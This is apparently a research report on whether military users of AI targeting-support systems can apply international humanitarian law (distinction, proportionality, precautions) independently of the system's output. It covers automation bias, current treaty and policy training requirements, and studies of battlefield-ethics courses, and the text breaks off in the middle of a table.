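# Training and testing military AI users on international humanitarian law: can they apply the rules independently of the system?

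## The rules, the systems, and what independent judgement means

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and states must teach these rules to their forces. Many of those forces now use AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give a person an identification, ranking, estimate or recommendation to use in making a decision. In this report, "output" means anything the software presents, and "operator" means anyone who uses, checks or approves that output, from the analyst at the screen to the commander who authorises the strike.

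People are legally responsible for their decisions, whatever the software contributed. It is much less clear whether people who have learned international humanitarian law can still apply it when the software's output is wrong, incomplete or merely persuasive.

### Three rules for an attack

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to "distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" and between civilian objects and military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct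 part in hostilities. In case of doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian, and a house or school is presumed not to be in military use. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a failure of distinction in December 2008, when decision-makers approved an airstrike in Gaza on people who seemed to be carrying rockets but were civilians with oxygen tanks.

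Proportionality concerns the civilians near a lawful target. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, an enemy lookout on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target. Destroying the block to kill him, with forty residents inside, would almost certainly be excessive, but a rifle shot would not. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgement to what the attacker could foresee, so a bad result alone does not prove that the decision was wrong.

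Article 57 lists the practical precautions required in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or the harm is excessive. If civilians work the day shift at an arms warehouse, a strike at night may be a feasible precaution.

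The duty to verify matters most for anyone who works from a screen. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that it requires using the most effective means reasonably available and getting more information where there is doubt. It does not require certainty or oblige an army to own sophisticated sensors. On his reading, bombing on mere suspicion itself violates the principle of distinction.

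The rules are also applied in order. A contribution to the Sanremo Roundtable (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021) puts precautions before proportionality, because no one can say what harm to expect until the weapon, time and angle of attack have been chosen. The duty then continues up to the attack, and sometimes during it.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025; the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Customary law, which binds states through general practice, contains many of the same rules. Quéguiner treats proportionality as a rule of both treaty and custom, and the duty to verify as codifying law that already existed.

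The Protocol does not explicitly require a human to do all this. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), identifies Article 57's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few explicit references to a human decision-maker. Some lawyers read the article as prescribing an analysis that a machine might one day complete. The ICRC disagrees, holding that people must make the legal determinations and that technical indicators cannot replace their judgement. The disagreement matters less for decision-support systems, because they leave the decision with a person.

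### What the system shows its user

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides what such software can do into describing, predicting and recommending. One product can do all three on a single screen. A descriptive output might be a map of known enemy positions, or a box around a vehicle in a video feed. A predictive output might give a convoy's likely destination, or the likelihood that a man is a fighter, based on whom he phones. A recommendation might rank targets or match a weapon to one of them.

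Older tools follow rules that a programmer wrote, so the same input always yields the same output. A machine-learning system builds its own model from examples. It might label an object a missile because the object statistically resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. This approach can work better on messy problems, but it makes it hard to work out why the system produced a given output. The ICRC adds that such systems can fail in ways no test anticipated.

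An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*. Its user must make the legal assessment before activating it and then hope that the assessment stays valid. If the weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, which is why that person's judgement matters so much.

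The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system in effect becomes an autonomous weapon, without any change of mode, if operators approve whatever it presents. Targeting systems such as Maven and Lavender are nominally decision-support systems.

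### One strike, from detection to approval

Suppose a surveillance drone is circling the edge of a town. The software draws a box around a moving vehicle and gives its position, speed and heading. These are *facts*, or as close to facts as sensors can get. The software also labels the vehicle a military supply truck, with 85 per cent confidence. This label is an *estimate*. The percentage reflects how closely the vehicle matches the system's training data, and it may be badly wrong if local bakers drive the same model of truck.

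The truck stops at a warehouse. The software counts eleven visits there by similar vehicles this month and marks the building as a probable ammunition store. This is another *estimate*, based on the assumption that vehicles that look alike visit for the same reason.

An analyst or commander now has to make a *legal judgement* about whether the warehouse is a military objective. "Probably an ammunition store" describes only its contents. Under Article 52, the warehouse qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it today offers a definite advantage. The 85 per cent figure also doesn't settle whether doubt remains in the legal sense, because the Protocol sets no percentage. The analyst or commander must either decide that the evidence suffices or keep the drone on station for another hour.

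The software next proposes a bomb and a time, and attaches a collateral damage estimate. Tools of this kind compute a score from the weapon, how it is delivered, the type of target and the civilians known to be nearby. The score is also an estimate, and it leaves out civilians nobody has counted. Holland Michel notes that in many militaries a score above a set threshold sends the decision to a higher commander. The threshold determines who decides, and a score below it does not make the harm proportionate, though it is probably tempting to read it that way when busy.

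Two *legal judgements* remain: whether a smaller bomb, a later hour or a warning would reduce the harm and still achieve the strike's purpose, and whether the remaining harm would be excessive for what the strike would achieve. The commander makes both judgements and approves the strike. Four minutes later, a bus pulls up outside the warehouse. If anyone notices, the duty to suspend the attack may apply, and the commander has to weigh the strike again.

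Designers do not have to keep these steps separate. The ICRC is concerned about systems that merge them and show the operator a single finished plan to approve or reject. The legal judgements must still be made, but the screen no longer shows where each one is needed.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output, such as when a commander strikes a bakery truck that the system has wrongly identified as a military target. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice something or to act because the system gave no alert, such as when they miss a bus in plain view on the video because no box appears around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, which means rejecting an automated output that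 was better than one's own judgement. A commander who once saw the software mistake a tractor for a tank, and has overruled it ever since, may kill civilians whom it had correctly flagged.

Blanchard and Bruun quote the political scientist Ingvild Bode's definition of automation bias as trusting a system's outputs above one's own critical thinking. An operator who defers to a system that really is better shows bias under this definition, but not under one based on the accuracy of the output. The accuracy standard is more useful for a test, because Bode's would reward operators for sticking to their own judgement even when the system is better.

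Some errors go unnoticed because the operator and the system agree. Greipl gives the example of a disabled civilian whose gait or walking aid is missing from the training data, and whom the system flags as a possible threat. If the operator already finds the movement suspicious, the output confirms that suspicion. Greipl's post is a legal argument, and Holland Michel worked from interviews and published literature. Neither ran trials with military users, so their work makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

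### Three abilities

"Applying the law independently of the system" is too vague to test, and it helps to split it into three abilities.

The first is knowing the rule. An operator who knows it can state the two-part test for a military objective, or say what Article 57 requires in case of doubt. A written exam can test this.

The second ability is applying the rule to given facts without help. The operator reads a description of the warehouse, the workers and the available weapons, and says whether the attack may go ahead and why. The answer is the operator's unaided judgement if it is recorded before the system shows any output. People can know a rule by heart and still miss that it applies to the case in front of them, so passing the examination does not show that they have this ability.

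The third ability is responding correctly when the system's output conflicts with one's own judgement, which sometimes means holding firm and sometimes giving way. The conflict may also come from an omission, as when a collateral damage estimate looks complete but the operator remembers a clinic that it leaves out. The first two abilities do not guarantee the third, since an officer may judge a case perfectly on paper but drop the answer as soon as a screen displays a different one with 93 per cent beside it.

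A hypothetical example illustrates the third ability. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no identifications, the operator alone gets 80 right, the system gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 72 cases, both be wrong in 2, and disagree in the other 26, of which the system will be right in 18. An operator who never changes an answer will score 80, one who always defers to the system will score 90, and one who could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed would score 98.

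Two rates describe what an operator does with those 26 cases. The harmful switch rate is the share of the 8 correct unaided judgements that the operator abandons after seeing a wrong output. The helpful switch rate is the share of the 18 wrong unaided judgements that the operator corrects after seeing a right output. An operator who always defers to the system scores 100 per cent on both, and one who always refuses to switch scores zero on both, so either rate alone would make one of them look excellent.

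### When the system is the only source

A serious objection is that operators often have no facts except those the system gives them, so it is unclear what they could base an independent judgement on. Blind deference also beat unaided judgement by ten cases in a hundred in the example above. If those ten cases are misidentified civilians, teaching officers to trust their own judgement would lead them to kill more civilians.

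The problem in the first half of the objection existed before AI. Quéguiner wrote in 2006 that, in the great majority of cases, those who plan or decide on attacks rely on indirect information from intelligence or reconnaissance services. The law does not expect them to know the target personally. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information, and the commander is responsible for a wrong decision made on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Those who depend on others for the facts have always had to judge what those facts mean in law.

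The second half is a strong argument for questions of fact. If a system has proved better than operators at telling trucks from tanks in conditions like the current ones, an operator with no further information should usually accept its label. But this is hard to establish in war, because an enemy who changes tactics can quickly make the training data obsolete. An overall accuracy score also does not show which kinds of mistakes the system makes, and the law treats them differently because it requires doubt to be resolved in favour of civilian status. For proportionality, it is hard to define a "more accurate" system, because no later observation can establish whether the harm was excessive.

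A workable definition of independence is the ability to check, question and refuse an output, since independence cannot mean having one's own separate set of facts. The ICRC asks for something similar. It wants users to understand an output well enough to challenge it, to be able to compare it with another source and disregard it where appropriate, and to have time to deliberate. It adds that relying on one output alone is unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess the available information. On this view, an operator can depend on the system for nearly every fact and still exercise judgement, much as a judge depends on witnesses.

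The reply fails where there is no second source. A judge can cross-examine a witness and hear another. An operator whose video, map and intercepts all pass through one fused display may be seeing the same error repeated, in which case agreement between them is worth little. The operator can still refuse to strike, and when an attack can wait, the law often calls for getting more information or not striking. But the operator first needs a reason to doubt the output. If a false output is coherent and presented with confidence, it gives no such reason, and the operator never applies the rule on doubt.

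Independent judgement also fails when there is no time for it. Holland Michel cites estimates that the time needed for target search and analysis could fall from hours to minutes, and for other processes from minutes to seconds. Haste caused harm before this software existed. Quéguiner repeats an account of the 2003 war in Iraq in which collateral damage assessment worked rather well for planned targets but poorly for those that appeared suddenly, often resulting in disproportionate bombing. In air defence, refusing to fire can also lead to deaths, because the missile may be real.

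In such conditions, more legal training for the operator will probably change little, because the decisions that matter came earlier, when someone chose how many sources the operator would see and how many seconds they would have.

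## What law and military policy require before deployment

Treaties, national directives and political declarations all bear on how armed forces prepare operators before a system is deployed, but their force varies widely. Treaties require states to teach IHL to their forces and give commanders legal advice. Newer policies on AI and autonomy also call for training on the system itself, and some identify automation bias as a danger. But none of the instruments below requires a state to find out, before deployment, whether a given operator can recognise a wrong output and still apply the law correctly.

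These documents cover legal duties and military users, and the newer ones also cover AI. They record what states have promised or ordered, but they are not evidence that operators can do what the training is supposed to teach.

### Teaching, advice and command

Article 83 of Additional Protocol I commits states to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol "as widely as possible" in peace and war, and in particular to include them in military instruction. Military or civilian authorities who take on responsibility for applying the treaties during a conflict must be "fully acquainted" with the text. This higher standard probably covers a commander who approves strikes but not the analyst whose label the commander relies on, so the analyst gets only the general instruction.

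Even the higher standard covers only knowledge of the rules. The article also does not specify how often to repeat the teaching or how to check that people learned from it.

Under Article 82, states must have legal advisers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders on applying the treaties and on what to teach the troops. This doesn't mean that every system user has a lawyer present, and the errors a lawyer can catch depend on the information they see. In the warehouse example, a legal adviser would probably object if the commander read "probable ammunition store" and inquired no further. But the adviser could not tell that the trucks belonged to a bakery without seeing the video or some other source.

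Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches, to suppress and report those that occur, and to make sure their subordinates know their obligations. If a commander learns that the night shift approves every recommendation within seconds, the article arguably obliges the commander to step in, because failing to do what is feasible to verify a target breaches Article 57. But someone has to check the approval times first, and Article 87 does not mention keeping such records.

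These articles bind only parties to the Protocol, and the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind all three states and require them to include the Conventions in military instruction. However, the Conventions mostly protect people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under occupation, and have few rules on choosing targets. For a state outside the Protocol, the duty to teach proportionality to a targeting officer therefore comes mainly from customary law and the state's own orders.

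### The legal training forces already run

The 2017 edition of the US Army's training regulation divided law-of-war instruction into three levels, for recruits, units and the Army's schools. Units had to hold this training every year, and again before a deployment if ordered to. A military lawyer, or a paralegal sergeant certified by one, taught the class and evaluated performance against set standards. Commanders were supposed to fit the content to their missions and work it into field exercises.

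On paper, the training in the Army's 2017 regulation is more demanding than a lecture and a quiz. The regulation also allowed a unit to include a screen with a wrong label in the exercise, but did not require it. In 2025 the Army issued a new edition that cut back mandatory training. That September, the defense secretary also told the whole department to tie its mandatory courses to warfighting, or else merge them, hold them less often or drop them. The 2017 text therefore shows how the Army designed the training, but it may be a poor guide to what units do now.

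The British Army has long treated operational law as one of its Military Annual Training Tests, alongside shooting, fitness and first aid. A yearly requirement goes beyond what Article 83 requires. But a test for the whole army has to set a common minimum for every role and rank, and an analyst who spends the year checking machine-generated target labels needs much more than that minimum.

### From the law to the system

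The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024), written to support Canadian diplomacy on the subject, quotes the directive's central requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Training on a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics should allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

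The directive binds the department's own people, and a later secretary can rewrite it. It covers weapons, including semi-autonomous ones that find possible targets and alert an operator to them. It is much less clear that it covers a stand-alone program that ranks buildings on a headquarters laptop, even if an airstrike follows an hour later.

The United States argued in a 2018 paper to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons that no single level of judgement is "appropriate" for every weapon and every kind of fighting. This is reasonable, because an air-defence crew with seconds to decide cannot deliberate like a planning cell with two days, and one rule for both would be either useless or impossible to follow. But nobody can fail a standard that varies with the circumstances if it hasn't been written down for any of them. The directive is flexible enough to allow a force to set a standard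 for each system and each job, but the requirement to train doesn't by itself produce one.

The same American paper distinguishes judgement from control, since an operator can have complete control over a weapon and still use it badly.

West argues that "appropriate care" means making conscious decisions about a particular case, informed by how the system works, the operator's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and IHL. On this account, commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline before they can fairly be held responsible for what an AI system does. This legal argument is sensible, but it doesn't include a standard for how much training would be enough.

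### The Political Declaration and British policy

The United States also drafted the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. West counted 54 endorsing states in September 2024, up from an initial 32.

Its training provision, measure G, covers "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". This is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it includes decision-support software as well as weapons, and the approving commander as well as the analyst. Under the measure, states should train these people to "sufficiently understand" a system's capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

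The judgements in measure G are about using the system, such as whether it is suited to a particular town, the weather, and an enemy that has started placing rocket launchers in civilian buildings. An operator could judge all of that correctly and still misjudge whether a warehouse is a military objective. The declaration separately states that military use of AI must comply with IHL, but measure G does not combine the two subjects in one course or test.

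Measure G does not mention algorithm aversion. Training could greatly reduce automation bias by making operators reject nearly everything the system recommends, so a state that took the provision seriously would have to measure the helpful switch rate as well as the harmful one.

Canada and Portugal lead a working group that is meant to put this measure into practice, along with one on appropriate care and another on systems whose methods and data military personnel can audit.

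British policy is more binding. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The first part of a joint service publication is a directive that people in defence must follow, though it is departmental policy and not legislation. JSP 936 implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Because the policy covers AI across defence, it applies to decision-support systems whether or not they count as weapons.

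The reference to outputs is useful because it covers confidence figures, such as the 85 per cent on the supply truck. But "appropriately" is as vague as "sufficiently" in the Political Declaration. One commander could require a two-week course and another a slide deck, and both could believe they had complied.

### What the ICRC recommends

The most detailed provisions on decision-support systems come from the ICRC, which cannot bind any state. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) has an annex of sixteen preliminary recommendations for armed forces and developers.

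Under the recommendation on training, every user should learn how the system works, how it generates its outputs, and where it is weak, including how an adversary might fool it. Training should also teach users to recognise automation bias and limit its effects, and should include continuing exercises and simulations in realistic settings. The recommendation sets no pass mark and does not require users to demonstrate these skills before using the system.

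A separate recommendation is that developers test a system with users in conditions that simulate armed conflict, including an enemy who uses deception and civilians who behave realistically. Developers should consider how users are likely to interact with the system, whether the system affects users' ability to comply with IHL, especially their ability to tell civilians from combatants, and the risk of automation bias. This comes closer than anything in the Political Declaration to testing whether users can apply the law while using the AI.

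However, passing such a test would qualify the product, not the person using it. Suppose twenty experienced targeting officers try a system and catch most of its mistakes. The developer learns that people like them can use it safely, at least in simulation. If a replacement arrives eighteen months later after a three-day course, the trial is little evidence that this officer will catch the mistakes too. Armies do not usually issue a rifle to someone because other people shot well with it. But if the twenty officers had missed most of the mistakes, the fault would probably lie in the design, and testing each new arrival would be an expensive way to find it again. A force therefore needs to test both the system and each person who will use it.

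The ICRC also argues that existing law requires states to consider user behaviour. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. In the ICRC's view, these reviews must include decision-support systems that are part of a weapon or the process of using it, and must take account of tendencies such as automation bias. For other AI systems involved in decisions to use force, it considers review to be at least good practice.

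If that reading is right, a reviewer who must take automation bias into account needs some evidence of how users behave with the system, and the best evidence would be a trial. The ICRC doesn't spell this out. The argument is weakest on the word "method", because a state could reply that software that only informs a decision is no more a method of warfare than a map is. That reply is reasonable for a database of road closures, but much less reasonable for a program that selects buildings and proposes a bomb for each.

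Several other recommendations concern the conditions in which people have to use their training. One repeats the ICRC's warning against relying on a single output. Another is that armed forces should consider slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. A well-trained operator with only eleven seconds to decide would benefit more from extra time than from another course. Armed forces should also examine, after operations, how users responded to outputs as well as whether the software worked.

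### The UN draft

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, does the detailed work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group already held in its 2023 report that human operators must receive adequate training.

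The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, was more specific. Before deployment and throughout a system's life, states should use testing, including realistic simulations, and "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" to ensure that operators and their chain of command understand the system's capabilities and limitations. States should also prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible. Another provision recommends training people to understand their instructions, which must be consistent with IHL, and the limits of the system's autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use it.

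All of these provisions use "should", although the draft used "must" elsewhere, for example on holding individuals accountable. It also described the measures on testing, training and automation bias as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, which treats them as separate from those obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement the campaign made to the group in March, recommended deleting those words so that the measures could become binding requirements.

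On 3 September 2026, however, the chair presented a revised draft and explained a small change to paragraph 39, which appears to come from the earlier provision on understanding. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood".

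Diplomats would understandably accept this wording, since no government can guarantee what each lieutenant understands. But it changes the evidence a state needs. A state has to examine operators to show that they understand a system, while a clear manual might be enough to show that they can understand it. The older wording gave states some reason to examine operators, though it did not require them to.

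The group adopted its report overnight on 4–5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also listed removals, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It did not mention training among the removals or the gains.

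The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August to keep the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and argued that testing in realistic and variable conditions was essential for human control to be meaningful. These requirements matter for training because someone must establish a system's limitations before a course can teach them. If the supplier can't explain when the software fails, an instructor can teach little except general caution, which risks producing operators who distrust everything equally.

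Before the report was adopted, Türkiye put a narrow reading of it on the record. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that even its "must" provisions apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. The delegate also rejected reading "human judgment" and "control" as new legal standards beyond IHL. Other states may read the text differently, but the report needed consensus, so it could hardly impose on Türkiye a duty that Türkiye had disclaimed a few hours earlier.

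UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four morning workshops for delegates during the same session, run by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Each used realistic scenarios of autonomous weapons in use on land, at sea or in the air, with questions about whether the use would comply with IHL. The workshops somewhat resembled legal training, and their scenarios could be good material for a test. But they were discussions for diplomats, and the programme doesn't mention scored answers or system outputs for participants to accept or reject.

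### The November 2026 review conference

The expert report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and that a binding protocol remains possible.

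The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed binding commitments, while nearly a hundred states wanted a treaty quickly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference changed nothing immediately for those responsible for training operators. The process is unlikely to produce a rule on training before 2028, and even then it may be only a recommendation.

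Any training requirement the states agree on in 2028 may also miss most decision-support systems, because the group's work concerns autonomous weapons. Before the September report was adopted, the chair recorded that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, an air-defence system with an automatic mode could fall within the definition even if its crew normally decides each engagement. Software that marks a warehouse and leaves the attack to a pilot would not, because it cannot engage anything. Even a strict requirement could therefore leave out the analyst and commander in the warehouse example.

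## What IHL training achieves without AI

States have to teach IHL, and many armies do so every year, but researchers have rarely checked what the teaching achieves. An officer who can't apply a rule to a simple written case is unlikely to apply it when an AI system's output conflicts with it, so any test with AI needs a baseline measured without it. None of the studies below involved an AI system. Most had military participants, but only some asked people to apply a rule of IHL to a case.

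Training can change what people know, what they think is right, what they say they would do, and what they actually do. These outcomes often don't match. A soldier can pass the law exam, agree with the law and promise to report anyone who breaks it, and then fail to report a friend who does. Conduct matters most to civilians, but it is the hardest outcome to measure because researchers can seldom watch soldiers in combat.

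### What soldiers in Iraq reported

During the Iraq war, the US military sent teams to survey the mental health of its troops. The fourth team's survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), was the first to ask about battlefield ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the survey's main figures for 1,320 soldiers. Thirty-seven per cent said they had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13 per cent said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. Only 36 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 per cent for injuring or killing an innocent one.

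The survey did not compare trained soldiers with untrained ones or test what anyone knew, so these figures cannot show whether legal training failed. People know without a course that killing an innocent person is wrong, so the 56 per cent who did not commit to reporting it probably did not lack legal knowledge. Loyalty and fear of the consequences are likelier explanations.

The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* describes the response, which included more battlefield ethics in all courses for junior leaders. Congress also asked for a plan, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covered ways to improve ethics training. When another team surveyed 2,195 soldiers in mid-2007, the answers had barely changed. Thirty-four per cent had insulted non-combatants, 14 per cent had damaged property, and 34 per cent would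 report mistreatment. According to Warner and colleagues, nobody had yet developed a systematic programme, so these results are not evidence that ethics training fails.

### A 90-minute course

The American general commanding the division in central Iraq then ordered a course for everyone under him. The division's psychiatrist led the team that wrote it, which included a military lawyer, a surgeon and a chaplain. A session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the small groups that fought together.

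Each leader had a script and a disc of film clips. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed a unit searching a village just after a fight. Another, from *Black Hawk Down*, raised the question of whether a child was a combatant. The discussions covered the basics of the law of war, the treatment of the wounded, looting, the duty to report violations, and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its members may use force.

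Warner and colleagues assessed the course in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment, 397 of the soldiers answered a survey. The training took place between December 2007 and January 2008. Three to four months later, the researchers drew 500 names at random from the same brigade, and 421 of those soldiers completed a second survey. The study had no untrained control group, and because both surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not follow individuals from one to the other.

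| Kind of outcome | Survey item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived clarity | Training made clear how to behave towards non-combatants | 74% | 97% |
| Attitude | Torture should be allowed if it will save a soldier's life | 39% | 27% |
| Stated intention | Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 59% |
| Stated intention | Would report a unit member for violating the rules of engagement | 37% | 62% |
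| Reported conduct | Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 30% | 21% |
| Reported conduct | Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 14% | 5% |
| Reported conduct | Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 3% (not significant) |
| Reported conduct of others | Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3% | 3% (not significant) |

The table has no row for knowledge because the researchers did not test it. Soldiers who say that training made the rules clear may still misunderstand them.

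The largest gains were in what soldiers said they would do. Reported conduct also improved, though less evenly. The two questions about whether the unit followed its rules of engagement come closest to measuring whether people applied a rule, and the answers to them did not change significantly. However, only 13 soldiers before the course and 11 after it said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement, so the survey could have detected only a very large effect.

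Warner and colleagues have a decent argument that the course caused the improvement. In the 2007 survey across Iraq, soldiers who had been in the country longer reported more unethical behaviour and less willingness to report it, so one would have expected the brigade to get worse without the course.

But the study's own data also suggest that mistreatment may have fallen because the later months of the deployment were quieter. Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences went with about 7 per cent higher odds of damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily, so ten points roughly doubled the odds. Only 28 soldiers admitted to either, so the estimate is imprecise. In the first survey, 50 per cent of soldiers had come under attack or ambush, and in the second, some seven months later, 51 per cent had. If those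 answers cover the whole deployment, as the wording of the question suggests, either the same soldiers kept getting attacked or the later months were quieter. A quieter period could have reduced mistreatment without any course, but it is a less convincing explanation for the jump in willingness to report.

Self-reporting is the other weakness. The soldiers' own commanders had recently told them, from a script, which behaviour they expected. An anonymous survey removes the fear of punishment, but people still know which answer is approved. The researchers reply that three months had passed and that they deliberately softened several questions, for example by asking about damage "when it was not necessary", which made honest answers easier. But the answers then also depend on what a soldier considers necessary, which the course may have changed. A soldier who kicked in as many doors as before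 might now think more of them necessary, or fewer.

The course probably changed what soldiers believed their leaders wanted, and it may well have changed how some of them behaved, which is a good result for 90 minutes. But this result concerns self-control under stress, and the operator in the warehouse example has a different problem. An analyst who mistakes a bakery truck for a military one is not acting out of anger, so discussing *Platoon* would do little to prevent the mistake.

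### Knowing a rule and keeping it

The ICRC's 2004 study *The Roots of Behaviour in War* similarly argued that fighters who know the humanitarian rules, and agree with them, still break them when group pressure, obedience and a sense of being the real victim make doing so feel justified. It recommended clear orders and effective sanctions more than appeals to moral values. Its successor, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), gave values a larger role and found that teaching the law together with the values behind it influences behaviour more than teaching the law alone. Neither study was a controlled trial of a course, so they explain why knowledge is not enough better than they show how much a given lesson adds.

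Researchers who want to improve on this evidence first have to find real soldiers. Andrew Bell, a political scientist who studies how officer training affects restraint towards civilians, and Thomas Gift hired a well-known market research firm to survey American soldiers online. *Fraud in Online Surveys* (Bell and Gift, 2023) reports that over 81 per cent of respondents seemed to have misrepresented their credentials to get in and collect the payment. The problem recurred across several of the firm's suppliers. Verifying who answers an online survey has become increasingly difficult, according to *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

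The weight a study of "military participants" deserves depends partly on whether they are who they claim to be. Warner and colleagues recruited within the brigade, and medical staff approached the soldiers in person, so the respondents were almost certainly genuine. Researchers who recruit officers through a commercial panel have to show how they checked identities, especially if they ask about legal judgement, because an impostor's answers may look much like a real officer's.

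### Trained people, one case and very different numbers

Even when training has worked, and officers know the law, accept it and intend to follow it, the best evidence is that they often reach substantially different conclusions about whether the same strike is proportionate.

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020, *European Journal of International Law*) tested this with 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Three of the same researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, describe the experiment in detail in a Hebrew research report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019). The experiment is unusually relevant here because it tested military officers on a legal rule, although it did not include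 AI advice.

Participants read about two planned attacks in a war between two armies, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small air base. The text specified that no less harmful way existed to gain the same advantage, so participants did not have to consider precautions and only had to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage. They first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes then chose one of four answers: the attack is allowed only if it endangers no civilians, it is allowed at almost any cost in civilian lives, it is allowed up to a number of deaths that the participant fills in, or "I cannot give a reasoned answer".

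Trained respondents largely agreed on the first question. Ninety-seven per cent of officers and 91 per cent of academics accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 74 per cent of the public, and the figures for the air base were slightly lower. Officers and academics understood that the law neither forbids all civilian deaths nor permits any number of them, and they chose those two extreme answers less often than the public did.

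They disagreed once they had to name a number. The table gives the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers from those who named one.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
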